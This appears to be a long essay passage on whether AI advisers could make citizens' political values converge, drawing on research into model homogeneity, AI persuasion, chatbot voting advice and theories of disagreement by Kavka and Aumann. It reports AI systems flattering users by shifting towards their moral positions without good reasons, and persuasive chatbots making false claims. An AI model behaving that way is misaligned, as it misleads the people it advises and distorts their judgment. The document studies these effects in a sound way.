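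Survey answers are good evidence of what models tell people who ask similar questions in the same language, and many voters will ask. They are weak evidence of what a model would recommend when the values it endorses conflict.

### Similar ideas in different words

Researchers have separately studied whether models write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined how models respond to open-ended requests, which have many good answers. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where the lead researcher is a doctoral student, the team collected 26,000 such requests from real users. The Decoder reports that individual models repeated themselves and that models from different companies produced the same ideas, sometimes in identical phrases.

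Two later studies seem to give conflicting results on whether this is getting worse. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, August 2026) compared 68 models that 12 companies and other developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered 100 of Jiang and colleagues' requests and suggested unusual uses for ten common objects, such as a shoe. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. Patel and colleagues measured the distance between lists as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and compared only models from different developers released around the same time. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the other requests.

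Qiu, Hu and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026) that models were becoming "more like themselves but not more like one another". The paper used 25 measures, including vocabulary, sentence structure, length, headings and stock opening phrases. Between 2024 and 2026, a model's answers to the same request became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21.

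The two studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Embeddings mostly capture an answer's topic, and two answers to the same request are bound to share a topic. Qiu and colleagues asked people to judge 90 pairs of answers, and found that embeddings tracked their judgments of meaning only moderately and their judgments of form hardly at all. One pair that the embedding model scored as very similar (0.85) got two out of five from the human judges. When Qiu and colleagues used embeddings alone, they also found models converging, so the two studies agree on the measure they share.

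Repetition may explain more of it, because the embedding distance between two models' answers would shrink as each model became more repetitive, even if their typical answers stayed equally far apart. The distance includes both the gap between the models' typical answers and the variation in each model's answers from one attempt to the next. Patel and colleagues took one answer per request from each model, so they could not separate the two. Qiu and colleagues, who used at least 30 answers per request, found an average distance of 0.176 between different models and 0.101 between two answers from the same model. More than half of the measured distance between models is therefore variation that a single model would show by itself.

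The teams also studied different models. Qiu and colleagues based their trend on fifteen models from five families, while Patel and colleagues covered most of the market.

Models may favor the same metaphors without having the same values. But Qiu and colleagues found that current models tend to "say similar things in different words", so a voter who consulted two AI advisers might mistake one set of considerations for two independent opinions.

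### Why models come to resemble one another

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is the main reason for the convergence they found, though they did not test it. Tunguz notes that 46% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, is in English. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-3 could reverse or overwrite values in culturally predictable ways before OpenAI had done much further training on it.

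*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) came closest to separating the effects of the first stage of training, on raw text, from those of the later stages, which teach a model to be a helpful assistant. The researchers took a model that had only been through the first stage and gave it some general instruction in answering questions, plus 30 examples of how to lay out a metaphor. None of the examples was about time, yet when asked for metaphors about time, the model strongly favoured one image. Adding a single example with an image the model already favoured made that image more common still. When the researchers instead added an example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not use it and still wrote that time is a river in 48% of its answers. They had to repeat an implausible example five to seven times before the model used it.

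Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training reveals and strengthens habits from the first stage of training but does not create them. But they studied metaphors, and moral leanings may work differently, especially since companies use far more than seven examples to shape them. Mazeika and colleagues trained one model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even on questions not used in the training. DeepSeek's two models were far apart in The Economist's test, which also suggests that a company can move its models a long way.

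Later training could make models more alike or less alike. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the narrow core they found to this training, because every company is trying to produce a safe, predictable tool. Some developers also train their models on the output of other companies' models, a practice called distillation. Patel and colleagues could not rule this out as a cause of the similarity they measured. Models can also give the same advice because they draw on the same pages, as happened with the Japanese Communist Party.

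Governments and local trainers push AI systems toward different values. Герцен, in *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, reported in August 2026 on a Russian study which found that models absorb the values of the people who train them, particularly in the later stages of training. Chinese companies have to follow rules on political content, but their models don't always repeat the official line. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese and American models hundreds of sensitive questions. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when he asked whether China violates human rights.

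Companies also publish charters that describe how their models should behave. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first and also lists minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to hold standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in most people's ethics. The two documents overlap a good deal and differ mainly in which value they put first. This difference fits Brady's observation that, among earlier models, GPT deferred to users and Claude refused to lie for them.

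But a charter cannot settle every conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec required models to assume that users mean well and also to avoid helping anyone do harm, without always making clear which instruction took priority. The five OpenAI models they tested all broke the Spec 5 to 13 times as often on the requests that divided models most as on other requests. Claude, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed only moderately when asked to judge whether answers complied with the Spec. Even if every company adopted the same charter, their models would probably interpret it differently.

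## Does agreement among AI systems spread to citizens?

A nine-minute conversation with an AI system can shift a person's opinion on a political issue by about ten points on a hundred-point scale, and more than a third of that shift can last a month. In the experiments that found this, researchers told the system which side to argue, whereas the advisers in the tax vote have no such instructions. The experiments suggest that AI systems could bring citizens' opinions closer together if the systems all pushed the same way. But they don't show that users come to share the systems' values, because an opinion on an issue such as a tax is not a value.

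Advisers might influence citizens by arguing with them, telling them how to vote, helping them write, or choosing which options to mention. The evidence about argument is much better than the evidence about the rest.

### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the most capable models moved about 9 to 12 points towards the model's side. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

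Lin and colleagues tried to change people's choice between candidates, which proved harder. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was at least ten points, perhaps because fewer people had made up their minds.

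*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while people who already preferred the candidate their chatbot supported moved only slightly. If every AI adviser in a country argued for the same side, the people furthest from that side would probably move the most, bringing opinions closer together.

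If AI systems persuade citizens of a view, other people might find it hard to change their minds back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in points that each group produced, and how much further the AI moved people.

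| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and made it take a minute and a half to reply, as the debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. All of these conversations were typed, so a candidate talking to people in the street might do better.

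### Did anyone's values change?

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. "Moral reframing", which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, worked less well than the simple instruction.

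This suggests that most participants changed their judgments about facts but kept their values, like a voter who comes to support the tax cut after hearing a reassuring pension forecast. But the forecast might be wrong, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to facts.

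Neither team studied people who talk to the same adviser for years. As a rough illustration, suppose that each monthly conversation moves someone ten points and that 40% of her total shift remains a month later. After the second conversation she has moved 14 points, and the total levels off at about 17. In reality, later conversations might move her less, because the adviser runs out of new facts, or more, because she comes to trust it. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot and are exposed to many competing messages.

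### Voting advice

Advisers can also affect votes without arguing, if people ask for a recommendation and take it. In the Japanese study of invented voters, Miyazaki and Hall found that a single stated opinion could determine which party a model recommended. When a voter opposed amending the constitution, the probability that a model would recommend the Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A voter's sex made a difference of at most seven points. The researchers repeated the test in March 2026 with four more powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and found the same pattern.

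The researchers attribute the models' swings toward the Communists to the party's unusually open website and newspaper, which the models often classified as independent journalism. But they did not test this by removing the party's site from the search results. The two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet showed the largest swings to the Communists.

Real voters' opinions give a more favourable picture of AI advice. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a survey of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each person's position on taxes, immigration and climate, along with how much each issue mattered to her, and asked it to name a party. They then scored how well any party matched a voter:

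match = −Σ (importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

The sum covers all three issues, and a perfect match scores zero. Positions go from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. If a voter at 9 on immigration gives the issue an importance of 5, their match with a party at 6 loses 15 points.

A slim majority of voters matched the party Gemini named better than the one they had voted for, and just over 10% matched it worse. People with little formal education or little interest in politics stood to gain most. Gemini chose the same party as the formula in just under 70% of cases, and the differences were systematic. It recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever named Die Linke or the BSW, two smaller parties with left-wing economic policies.

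One set of chatbots sent left-wing Japanese voters to the Communists, while another chatbot steered Germans away from the left. The German result is not what one would expect from surveys that place most models on the left. The Dutch data protection authority found a third pattern before the October 2025 election in the Netherlands. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), the chatbots the authority tested put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and they almost never named some parties even when a voter's positions matched them perfectly. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. If Dutch voters had followed this advice, the chatbots' agreement would have pushed them into two opposed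 camps.

Agreement among AI systems may not spread to voters. Miyazaki and Hall cite a 2025 article by Velez, Green and Sevi. According to its title, chatbot voting advice applications "inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters", whom one might have expected to be easy to persuade.

### Help with writing

Someone who asks an AI assistant to draft a letter about a tax may end up signing a letter that expresses the assistant's opinion, even though she didn't ask for it. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and those they reported in a survey afterwards.

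Most later work has measured what people write rather than what they believe. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of how a shared assistant could make everyone's style more alike. Each writer has a style she prefers, and after each exchange with the assistant her actual style changes as follows:

new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style]

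Here α is how quickly she changes, and λ is how strongly she conforms to the assistant, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). After many exchanges she settles at the mixture in the square brackets, whatever α is.

Suppose one writer wants to open 60% of her letters with a personal story, another wants to open only 10% that way, and the assistant does so 20% of the time. If λ, the weight on the assistant's rate, is 0.8 for both writers, they end up at 28% and 18%, and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 10. If the company keeps retraining the assistant on what these two write, the assistant drifts to 35% and the writers to 40% and 30%, which leaves the gap at 10 points.

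Personalisation can preserve more of the difference. Suppose each writer has her own assistant, and a share ρ of what it learns comes from her writing while the rest comes from everyone's. The gap that survives is then:

final gap = original gap × (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

About 17 of the 50 points remain when ρ is one half, and all 50 remain if each assistant learns only from its own user. Thejaswi and colleagues also argue that writers may conform more than is good for them collectively, because a standard style makes each person's writing clearer, but nobody considers what her distinctive voice was worth to other people.

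The model describes style, and applying it to values might be too reassuring. It assumes that each writer's preferences never change, so they always pull her back towards her old style. A persuasive adviser could change those preferences too.

Other evidence suggests that people's writing can become more alike without their thinking doing the same. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 competitions on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often have to pick an arbitrary starting number, called a seed, and many had long picked 42 as a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a seed used 42. Variable names and routine steps also became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Burtch found no comparable change in how competitors approached the problems.

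He suggests that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the assistant, and that only the delegated choices converge. On this account, a voter who tells her assistant to write against the tax cut keeps her opinion but loses some of her style, while one who asks it to write something sensible about the tax cut lets it choose the opinion too. Kaggle may be an unusually favourable case, because competitors win by finding something that others missed, and few people have a similar reason to hold original views on issues such as pensions.

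### What an adviser leaves out

An adviser that never argues or recommends anything still has to decide what to mention. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, studied this choice in eight families of openly available models, comparing versions trained only on raw text with versions that companies had trained further to be helpful assistants. They asked each model 64 variants of a question about the best solution to climate change, 50 times each, and recorded which solutions it mentioned.

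Further training made the models concentrate on a few technical answers. The odds that a large assistant would mention renewable energy were about 45 times those for a smaller model without the further training. Mentions of new economic systems and of social or political change became rare. Answers about poverty and homelessness showed a similar pattern. The odds of mentioning a universal basic income rose about 27-fold, and the odds of mentioning pension reform fell by about the same factor.

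Many of the questions asked for a one-sentence answer, which leaves little room for a second idea, so a curious user would hear about more options than these figures suggest. Peter and colleagues also tested only models, and did not measure whether readers' opinions narrowed. But omission could matter a great deal in the tax vote, because if no adviser brings up pension reform, voters may assume that they can only choose between the tax cut and the present rate.

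### What keeps citizens apart

AI advisers that flatter users by agreeing with all of them leave a country as divided as it was. In a small test by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's position on disputed moral questions without giving good reasons. Such advisers would also give people little practice in answering objections.

Whether an AI adviser flatters a voter or leads her may depend on how she starts the conversation. If she says she opposes the cut, the adviser can agree with her, but if she asks an open question, it has to rely on its own leanings or on what it finds online.

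Personalised assistants preserve differences only if they adapt their conclusions to the user. An assistant could use what it knows about a pensioner and a young parent to lead both to the same vote with different arguments. In the 2025 experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point to the models' effect, and each model still pushed participants towards a fixed position. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, by contrast, each assistant's norm moves towards its user.

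People can also choose between rival models. Miyazaki and Hall found that the five models differed considerably in how often they recommended each party. If people pick their AI advisers as many now pick their newspapers, conservatives and socialists may each settle on one that suits them and continue to disagree. Competition would preserve less disagreement where the rival models give similar answers. A left-wing voter in Japan who checked her first answer with a second company's model would probably have been recommended the Communist Party again.

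### Would the agreement be the citizens' own?

Suppose these forces are weak and, after years of advice, nearly everyone supports the tax cut. A government would normally treat such wide agreement as a strong reason to go ahead. But the agreement might be a much weaker reason if the advisers had produced it.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster discussed a related problem, adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting their wants to what they can get. The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster argued that such preferences are a poor guide to what a society should do. The fact that the fox doesn't want the grapes, for example, doesn't justify keeping them out of his reach. Elster contrasted adaptation with learning, as when someone who has lived in both a village and a city decides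 that she prefers the city. One way to tell them apart is to change what is available. If the fox wants the grapes as soon as he has a ladder, his earlier preference was adaptive.

Most AI persuasion does not fit this description. A voter who changes her mind after hearing a pension forecast has a reason for her new opinion, and she can still vote either way. Omission comes closer, because a voter who has never heard of pension reform may come to want a tax cut because it looks like the best option available. Elster's test would be to tell her about pension reform and see whether she still wants the tax cut.

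A citizen's opinion can be her own even if it came from outside her. People get their values from parents, teachers and friends, and they usually count those values as their own. A more promising test than the opinion's origin is whether she would endorse the change in her opinion once she learned what had caused it. The philosopher John Christman similarly argued in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that formed it, had she paid attention to it.

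This test gives sensible results in some of the cases above. Someone who learns that a forecast changed her mind will probably be content if it was accurate, but will want to think again if it was false. A left-wing voter in Tokyo who learned that her adviser had chosen a party partly because newspapers block AI companies would presumably want to look at the other parties.

The test is less reliable when people know only part of the cause. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved readers' views on policies by nearly ten points on average. Almost all the readers who saw a label identifying the message as AI-written believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded them. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Readers who know that an AI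 wrote a message still know very little about whether it was honest or what it left out, so these results are weak evidence that people endorse AI influence when they know about it.

More specific information does make a difference, though not always a good one. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists about a policy. It was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The warning made people less willing to accept a view that most experts hold. People can also disown a change of mind because they dislike its source, even if the change was for the better.

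She can also endorse a change too easily. If her adviser has taught her over many years to trust advisers, she will approve of however it has changed her opinions. The test would be more reliable if she learned the cause of the change from somebody else, heard the options her adviser had left out, listened to the opposing case from a system trained differently by other people, and still held the opinion a month later. An opinion that passed this test would have a good claim to be her own, even if an AI system first suggested it. If everyone in a country had grown up with similar advisers, it might be hard to find anyone independent enough to run the test.

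## Would shared values end political disagreement?

Shared values would not end political disagreement. People who value the same things can still have competing interests and expect different results from the same law. They may also have to agree on a single rule when several would do, or choose between two goods they all value. Capable AI could settle many factual disputes, but it would do much less to resolve competing interests. How much democratic institutions would still have to resolve depends on how extensive the agreement was and whether it was real.

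### Kavka's angels

Kavka (1995) disagrees with Madison's claim in *The Federalist 51* that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary." In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, he argues that morally perfect people would still have limited minds and lives of their own, so they could come into conflict without anyone being at fault.

People who share values may still read the same evidence differently, for the reasons Rawls called the burdens of judgment. Capable AI could resolve much of this disagreement, at least where events later show whose forecast was right.

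Angels may also disagree about how far a moral principle extends, what a moral term means, or how to apply a principle to a case. Two angels might agree that the state must keep its promises to pensioners but disagree about whether it promised a fixed sum or a decent income. An AI adviser could point out the ambiguity, but it could end the dispute only by persuading both angels to accept the same interpretation.

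Well-meaning people can also let their wishes affect their beliefs. Kavka counts a belief as motivated if a person's motives biased how she gathered evidence, even if the belief fits all the evidence she has. A man who dreads poverty in old age might read every article that predicts a pension shortfall and skip those that don't. An AI adviser would help if it showed him both sides, but it would make the problem worse if it flattered him.

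Kavka's angels can have legitimate conflicts of interest, as Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* explains in summarizing his argument. AI could help people find compromises, but they would still want incompatible things.

Kavka doubts that goodwill alone would settle these disputes, because some angels will care more about another value than about reaching agreement. He compares "compromisers" with "uncompromisers", who settle only on their own terms. An uncompromiser gets her way whenever she meets a compromiser, and Kavka assumes that people tend to copy what works. "Avengers" do better, because they stop compromising with anyone who has refused to compromise with them. Over the very long run, a society might swing between a majority of uncompromisers and a majority of avengers.

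People with the same values would have fewer disputes. But if one of those values was never to compromise on a matter of principle, they might still fight bitterly over how to apply their shared principles.

In *Why not anarchism?*, Brennan and Freiman (2022) argue that a fully just society would not need a state. They think morally perfect people would be horrified to find they were mistreating their neighbours, and would look for a peaceful way to settle the dispute. They could use a private arbitrator, as baseball players and teams do when they cannot agree on a fair salary. A state might even make things worse, since people who refuse to compromise would fight to control it.

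Kavka had considered arbitration and replied that an angel who ranks something else above keeping promises will either refuse to take part or break her word when it matters most. If someone forces her to comply, the arbitrator has in effect become a government. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) gives a related argument from Kant that a private association has only the powers its members transfer to it, so it cannot settle a dispute for people who never joined. A consumption tax applies to everyone who shops, including people who would never have agreed to arbitration.

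Brennan and Freiman may be right about perfect people, but AI advice that made citizens' values converge would not make the citizens perfect. People often fail to live up to their values, and the shared values might be bad. Kavka's argument shows that somebody needs the power to settle disputes, but that isn't enough to defend democracy, because a king or an AI system could have that power. The case for elections depends partly on what people would still disagree about.

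### Two families

Suppose everyone in the country believes that people should put their own family first. One voter's father lives on a state pension, and another voter has three small children and a low wage. Each approves of the other's loyalty, but they vote on opposite sides of a tax cut because they are putting different families first.

If two people valued all families equally, competing interests would not give them a reason to disagree. Given the same facts, both would add up the gains and losses across the whole country and reach the same answer, even if one of them would lose money by it. Competing interests therefore cause political conflict only if the shared values allow people to favour themselves or those close to them. Most people's values do allow this, and it is hard to imagine people giving it up because of an AI adviser, especially one that a company sells as being on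 the customer's side.

AI could help these two families strike a bargain. Brennan and Freiman give the example of a woman whose noisy woodworking spoils her neighbour's nap. If the neighbour values his nap more than she values woodworking, he can pay her to take up oil painting instead. Similarly, if the tax cut were worth $400 a year to the young family and cost the pensioner $300, the family could pay him $350 and both would gain. AI advisers might arrange millions of such deals at almost no cost.

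But before anyone can bargain, somebody has to decide whether the family must pay for the cut or the pensioner must pay to prevent it. The pensioner may also need the money far more than the family does but be unable to outbid them, whereas voting gives him as much say as someone richer.

### Same values, different forecasts

Now suppose that all voters care equally about everyone and agree on what is at stake. On a scale they all accept, the cut gains 10 if pensions stay funded and loses 15 if they do not. If p is the probability of a shortfall, the expected value of the cut is:

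10 × (1 − p) − 15 × p = 10 − 25p

A voter who puts the risk of a shortfall at 20% expects the cut to gain 5, so she supports it. One who puts the risk at 60% expects it to lose 5 and votes against it. Voters should favour the cut if they put the risk below 40% and oppose it if they put the risk higher. These voters disagree about the policy only because they disagree about how likely the pension fund is to fall short.

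Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, describes a society divided between "Affirmers" and "Deniers". The two sides would support the same policy if they agreed on one factual question, but they have argued about it for years and neither will change its view. Kappel assumes that neither side need be irrational. They start from different background beliefs and trust different authorities, and each has an explanation of how apparently rational opponents could be so wrong.

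Real disputes usually mix facts with values, as Kappel acknowledges. One of his examples is genetically modified food. In a 2010 survey, 59% of people in the European Union disagreed that it was safe for them and their families, although Kappel says no regulator or scientific study had documented a risk.

Losing a vote can be hard to accept even when the winners share one's values. A voter who fears a pension shortfall knows that the other side also wants to protect pensioners, but she thinks they are about to do serious harm by their own standards, and their good intentions will not prevent it. Kappel argues that it is surprisingly hard to say what would make a decision legitimate in such a dispute. Legitimacy is supposed to give people a reason to respect a decision they think is wrong, so it should be easier to recognise than the right answer. He considers several features of a policy,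 or of how a society chose it, that might make it legitimate, and finds none that clearly works for factual disputes.

Kappel also points out that people's values determine which facts matter to them. A voter who thinks the state should not provide pensions has little reason to care whether the fund runs short. If citizens' values converged, they would at least be arguing about the same facts.

### Which side of the road

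Some decisions are necessary even though nobody minds how they turn out. Drivers may not care whether they keep left or right, but they all have to do the same. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used such problems to argue that a society of angels would still need law. Lukina shows in *Angels, Demons, Us* that Thomas Aquinas made a similar argument centuries earlier. Aquinas thought that people would have needed someone to direct them towards the common good even if they had never sinned, because "many, as such, seek many things".

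Aquinas also noticed that general principles leave details open. He thought that natural law required societies to punish wrongdoers but that it did not set the penalty. Similarly, a country that agreed to cut its consumption tax would still have to choose a starting date and decide whether a lower rate for food applies to cake.

AI advisers would be very good at coordinating people. If every adviser recommended the same side of the road, drivers would hardly need a law. Larry Alexander, another legal theorist Lukina discusses, adds that even a group that could reach the right answer through discussion might spend more time on it than the answer is worth. Advisers could save people most of that time.

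Coordination is a poor reason to hold elections if the options are equally good, because a coin toss would do as well as a vote. People have more reason to vote when the options are equally good for the country but not for everyone in it. Two towns might be equally suitable for a new hospital, for example, but their residents will care which one gets it.

### Two goods that everyone wants

Even if voters agreed about the pension fund and had nothing personal at stake, they might have to choose between two things they all value. Suppose they agree that the tax cut would take 5 points from security in old age and add 5 points to relief for poor families. One voter weights security at 60% and relief at 40%, so the cut scores −3 + 2 = −1. Another voter reverses the weights and gets +1.

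Most people would say these two have the same values, but they will rank every policy the same way only if they also agree on how much weight each value gets.

The remaining disagreements would become milder as the weights moved closer together. With weights of 51% and 49%, the same cut scores −0.1 for one voter and +0.1 for the other, so neither has much reason to mind losing. Even partial convergence could therefore make politics much calmer. Disputes about facts may not soften in this way, because voters with identical weights can still expect opposite results. The arithmetic also assumes that people can measure security and relief on one scale, which Berlin denied.

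### Would AI bring beliefs together too?

A theorem suggests that rational people should not disagree about facts for long. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts with, and a posterior is the probability she gives an event once she has her evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have quite different evidence and never show it to each other.

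Aumann gives the example of two people who have a coin that may be biased. Both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Knowing each other's opinions is not enough to make people agree. Suppose, adapting another of Aumann's examples, that the pension fund faces four equally likely scenarios and runs short in scenarios 1 and 4. Anna can tell only whether the true scenario is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben can tell only whether it is scenario 4. If scenario 1 is true, Anna puts the risk of a shortfall at 1/2 and Ben puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but they still disagree.

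Their numbers are not yet common knowledge, because Ben thinks scenario 3 is possible, and in that scenario Anna would not know his number. The disagreement ends if they take turns announcing their numbers. When Ben announces 1/3, Anna learns that he has ruled out scenario 4. She then announces that her number is still 1/2. In scenario 3 she would now have said zero, so Ben rules out scenario 3 too and moves to 1/2.

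The proof uses the same idea. When the conversation ends, there is a set of scenarios that Anna and Ben both publicly accept might be true. If Anna's number is common knowledge, it must be the same in every one of them, so it equals the probability of a shortfall across the whole set. The same is true of Ben's. Since they began with the same prior, the two numbers must be equal.

Voters do not meet these conditions. The two who put the risk of a shortfall at 20% and 60% may have started with different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who had always received the same information would assign the same probabilities. Aumann noted that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) considers a common prior unlikely even between two people.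 If most citizens grew up learning about the world from similar advisers, their priors would presumably be closer than they are now.

Voters also suspect one another of bias, often correctly. Aumann mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people disregard unpleasant information. If Ben thinks Anna believes whatever frightens her, he will not treat her number as good evidence about the pension fund.

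The theorem also has assumptions that its usual statement leaves out. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four. It has to be common knowledge what the shared prior is, that both people update on it by the rules of probability, that a person who knows something knows that she knows it, and that both people update only on true information. Weakening any of these assumptions can allow people with the same prior to go on disagreeing openly. An AI adviser that occasionally invented a statistic would violate the last assumption. Once voters knew that advisers did this, two who disagreed could also each blame the other's adviser.

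Even people who met all the conditions might take too long to agree. Nayebi reports an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for two people with a common prior. The number of messages they need to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ grows no faster than 1/(δε²), regardless of how many possible situations they have to consider.

Nayebi's own method does not require a common prior. For two agents and one question, the upper limit on the number of messages grows with D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible situations. If the answer depends on thirty yes-or-no facts, D is more than a billion. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who repeatedly tell each other which action they expect to be best may have to exchange arbitrarily many bits of information, even when the underlying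 problem needs little communication.

These results are less discouraging than they look, because people can share their evidence as well as their opinions. Anna could show Ben the fund's accounts. AI systems could share evidence on a huge scale, and they may start with similar priors because they learned from overlapping collections of text. Their forecasts will probably converge before their users' do.

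Citizens could then adopt the shared forecast. If it put the risk of a shortfall at 30%, both voters would expect the tax cut to gain 2.5 and would support it. But they would agree because they had deferred to the advisers, not because they had combined what they each knew. A shopkeeper who had seen her competitors keep prices up after the last tax cut might never mention it. Aumann's theorem also does not show that people who agree are right, since their shared prior can be badly mistaken.

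### What elections and opposition parties would still do

The five institutions that usually appear in explanations of democracy would serve different purposes depending on whether agreement is full, partial or only apparent. Under full agreement, everyone ranks every policy the same way after taking values, forecasts and interests into account. Under partial agreement, people share values but still have some of the conflicts described above. Agreement is only apparent when surveys find it but some people are hiding their dissent, have not thought the matter through, or mean different things by the same words.

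With full agreement, nobody would need an election to choose between programmes. People would still need a way to remove a minister who took bribes or could not do the job, since officials can share the country's values and still fail to live up to them. A vote every few years on whether to keep the current officials might be enough, and courts and auditors could help.

Madison thought that angels who governed men would not need controls. Kavka planned to argue against him in a book, *Governing Angels*. One reason to side with Kavka is that well-meaning rulers make mistakes, as do AI systems that share everyone's values, and the people harmed are often the first to notice.

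If agreement were only partial, elections would continue much as they do now, though campaigns would focus more on forecasts and money. Brennan and Freiman note that even voters in a perfectly just society would have to find out which candidate's proposals would work best, including whether nuclear power is a better answer to climate change than solar and wind.

Elections may be most useful when people only appear to agree. A voter who is too embarrassed to tell her neighbours or her adviser that she opposes a tax cut can still vote against it in a secret ballot, provided the ballot offers that choice.

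If everyone fully agreed, an opposition party would have no programme of its own. Its leaders might still want to be in government, so they would have a reason to find and publicise the government's mistakes. Voters might tire of a party that only found fault, and the country could pay independent inspectors to look for mistakes instead. The inspectors would need protection from the people they inspected, whereas an opposition party has its own supporters to defend it.

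If people agreed only in part, the opposition would speak for voters who expected the pension fund to run short. If the tax cut passed and the fund did run short, the opposition would have good reason to say so, while the government would be tempted to explain the shortfall away. If people only appeared to agree, those with hidden doubts would need a way to find one another. The right to form a party would matter more to them than how many seats the current opposition held.

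### Federalism, minority rights and second chambers

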